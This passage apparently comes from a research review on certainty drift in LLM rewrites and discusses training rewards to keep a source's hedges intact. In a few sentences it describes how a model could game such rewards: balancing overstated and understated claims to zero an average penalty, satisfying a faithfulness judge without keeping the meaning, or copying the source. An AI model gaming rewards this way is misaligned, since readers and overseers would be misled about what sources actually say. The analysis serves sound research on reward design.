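Training could reduce drift without the cost of checking every draft. Belem and colleagues suggest training models on rewrites that preserve certainty, or using preference or reinforcement learning to penalise changes. These are also untested proposals. One possible reward for each rewrite is

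reward = quality − λ|δ|,

where δ is the change in certainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. The vertical bars matter because they remove the sign of the change. If training penalised only the average of δ over many rewrites, a model could get a perfect score by making half of its claims too strong and the other half too weak.

The reward would also need to cover other kinds of drift. *SCOPE* (2025) presents a method of preference training for faithful text. Its instructions for judging summaries define a faithful summary as one that contains only information the reader can infer from the source. A reward based on that definition would not prevent omissions.

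Some training meant to make models honest about uncertainty could increase drift. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes training a model to match its wording to its own confidence in an answer. A model rewriting someone else's report should instead match the confidence expressed in the report. If the report contains the sentence "the drug may work" and the model has high confidence that it does, this training would encourage the model to remove the hedge. One step of the method rewrites sentences to express a specified level of confidence, and researchers could adapt this step by taking the level from the source.

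Training on audience approval is a poor substitute for rewarding faithfulness, since El and Zou found slightly more misrepresentation after training models on what simulated customers preferred. But a model rewarded for faithfulness can learn to satisfy the judge without preserving the meaning. It could also get a perfect faithfulness score by copying the source, so the reward for quality has to depend on whether the text is fit for its purpose, such as being short or simple enough.
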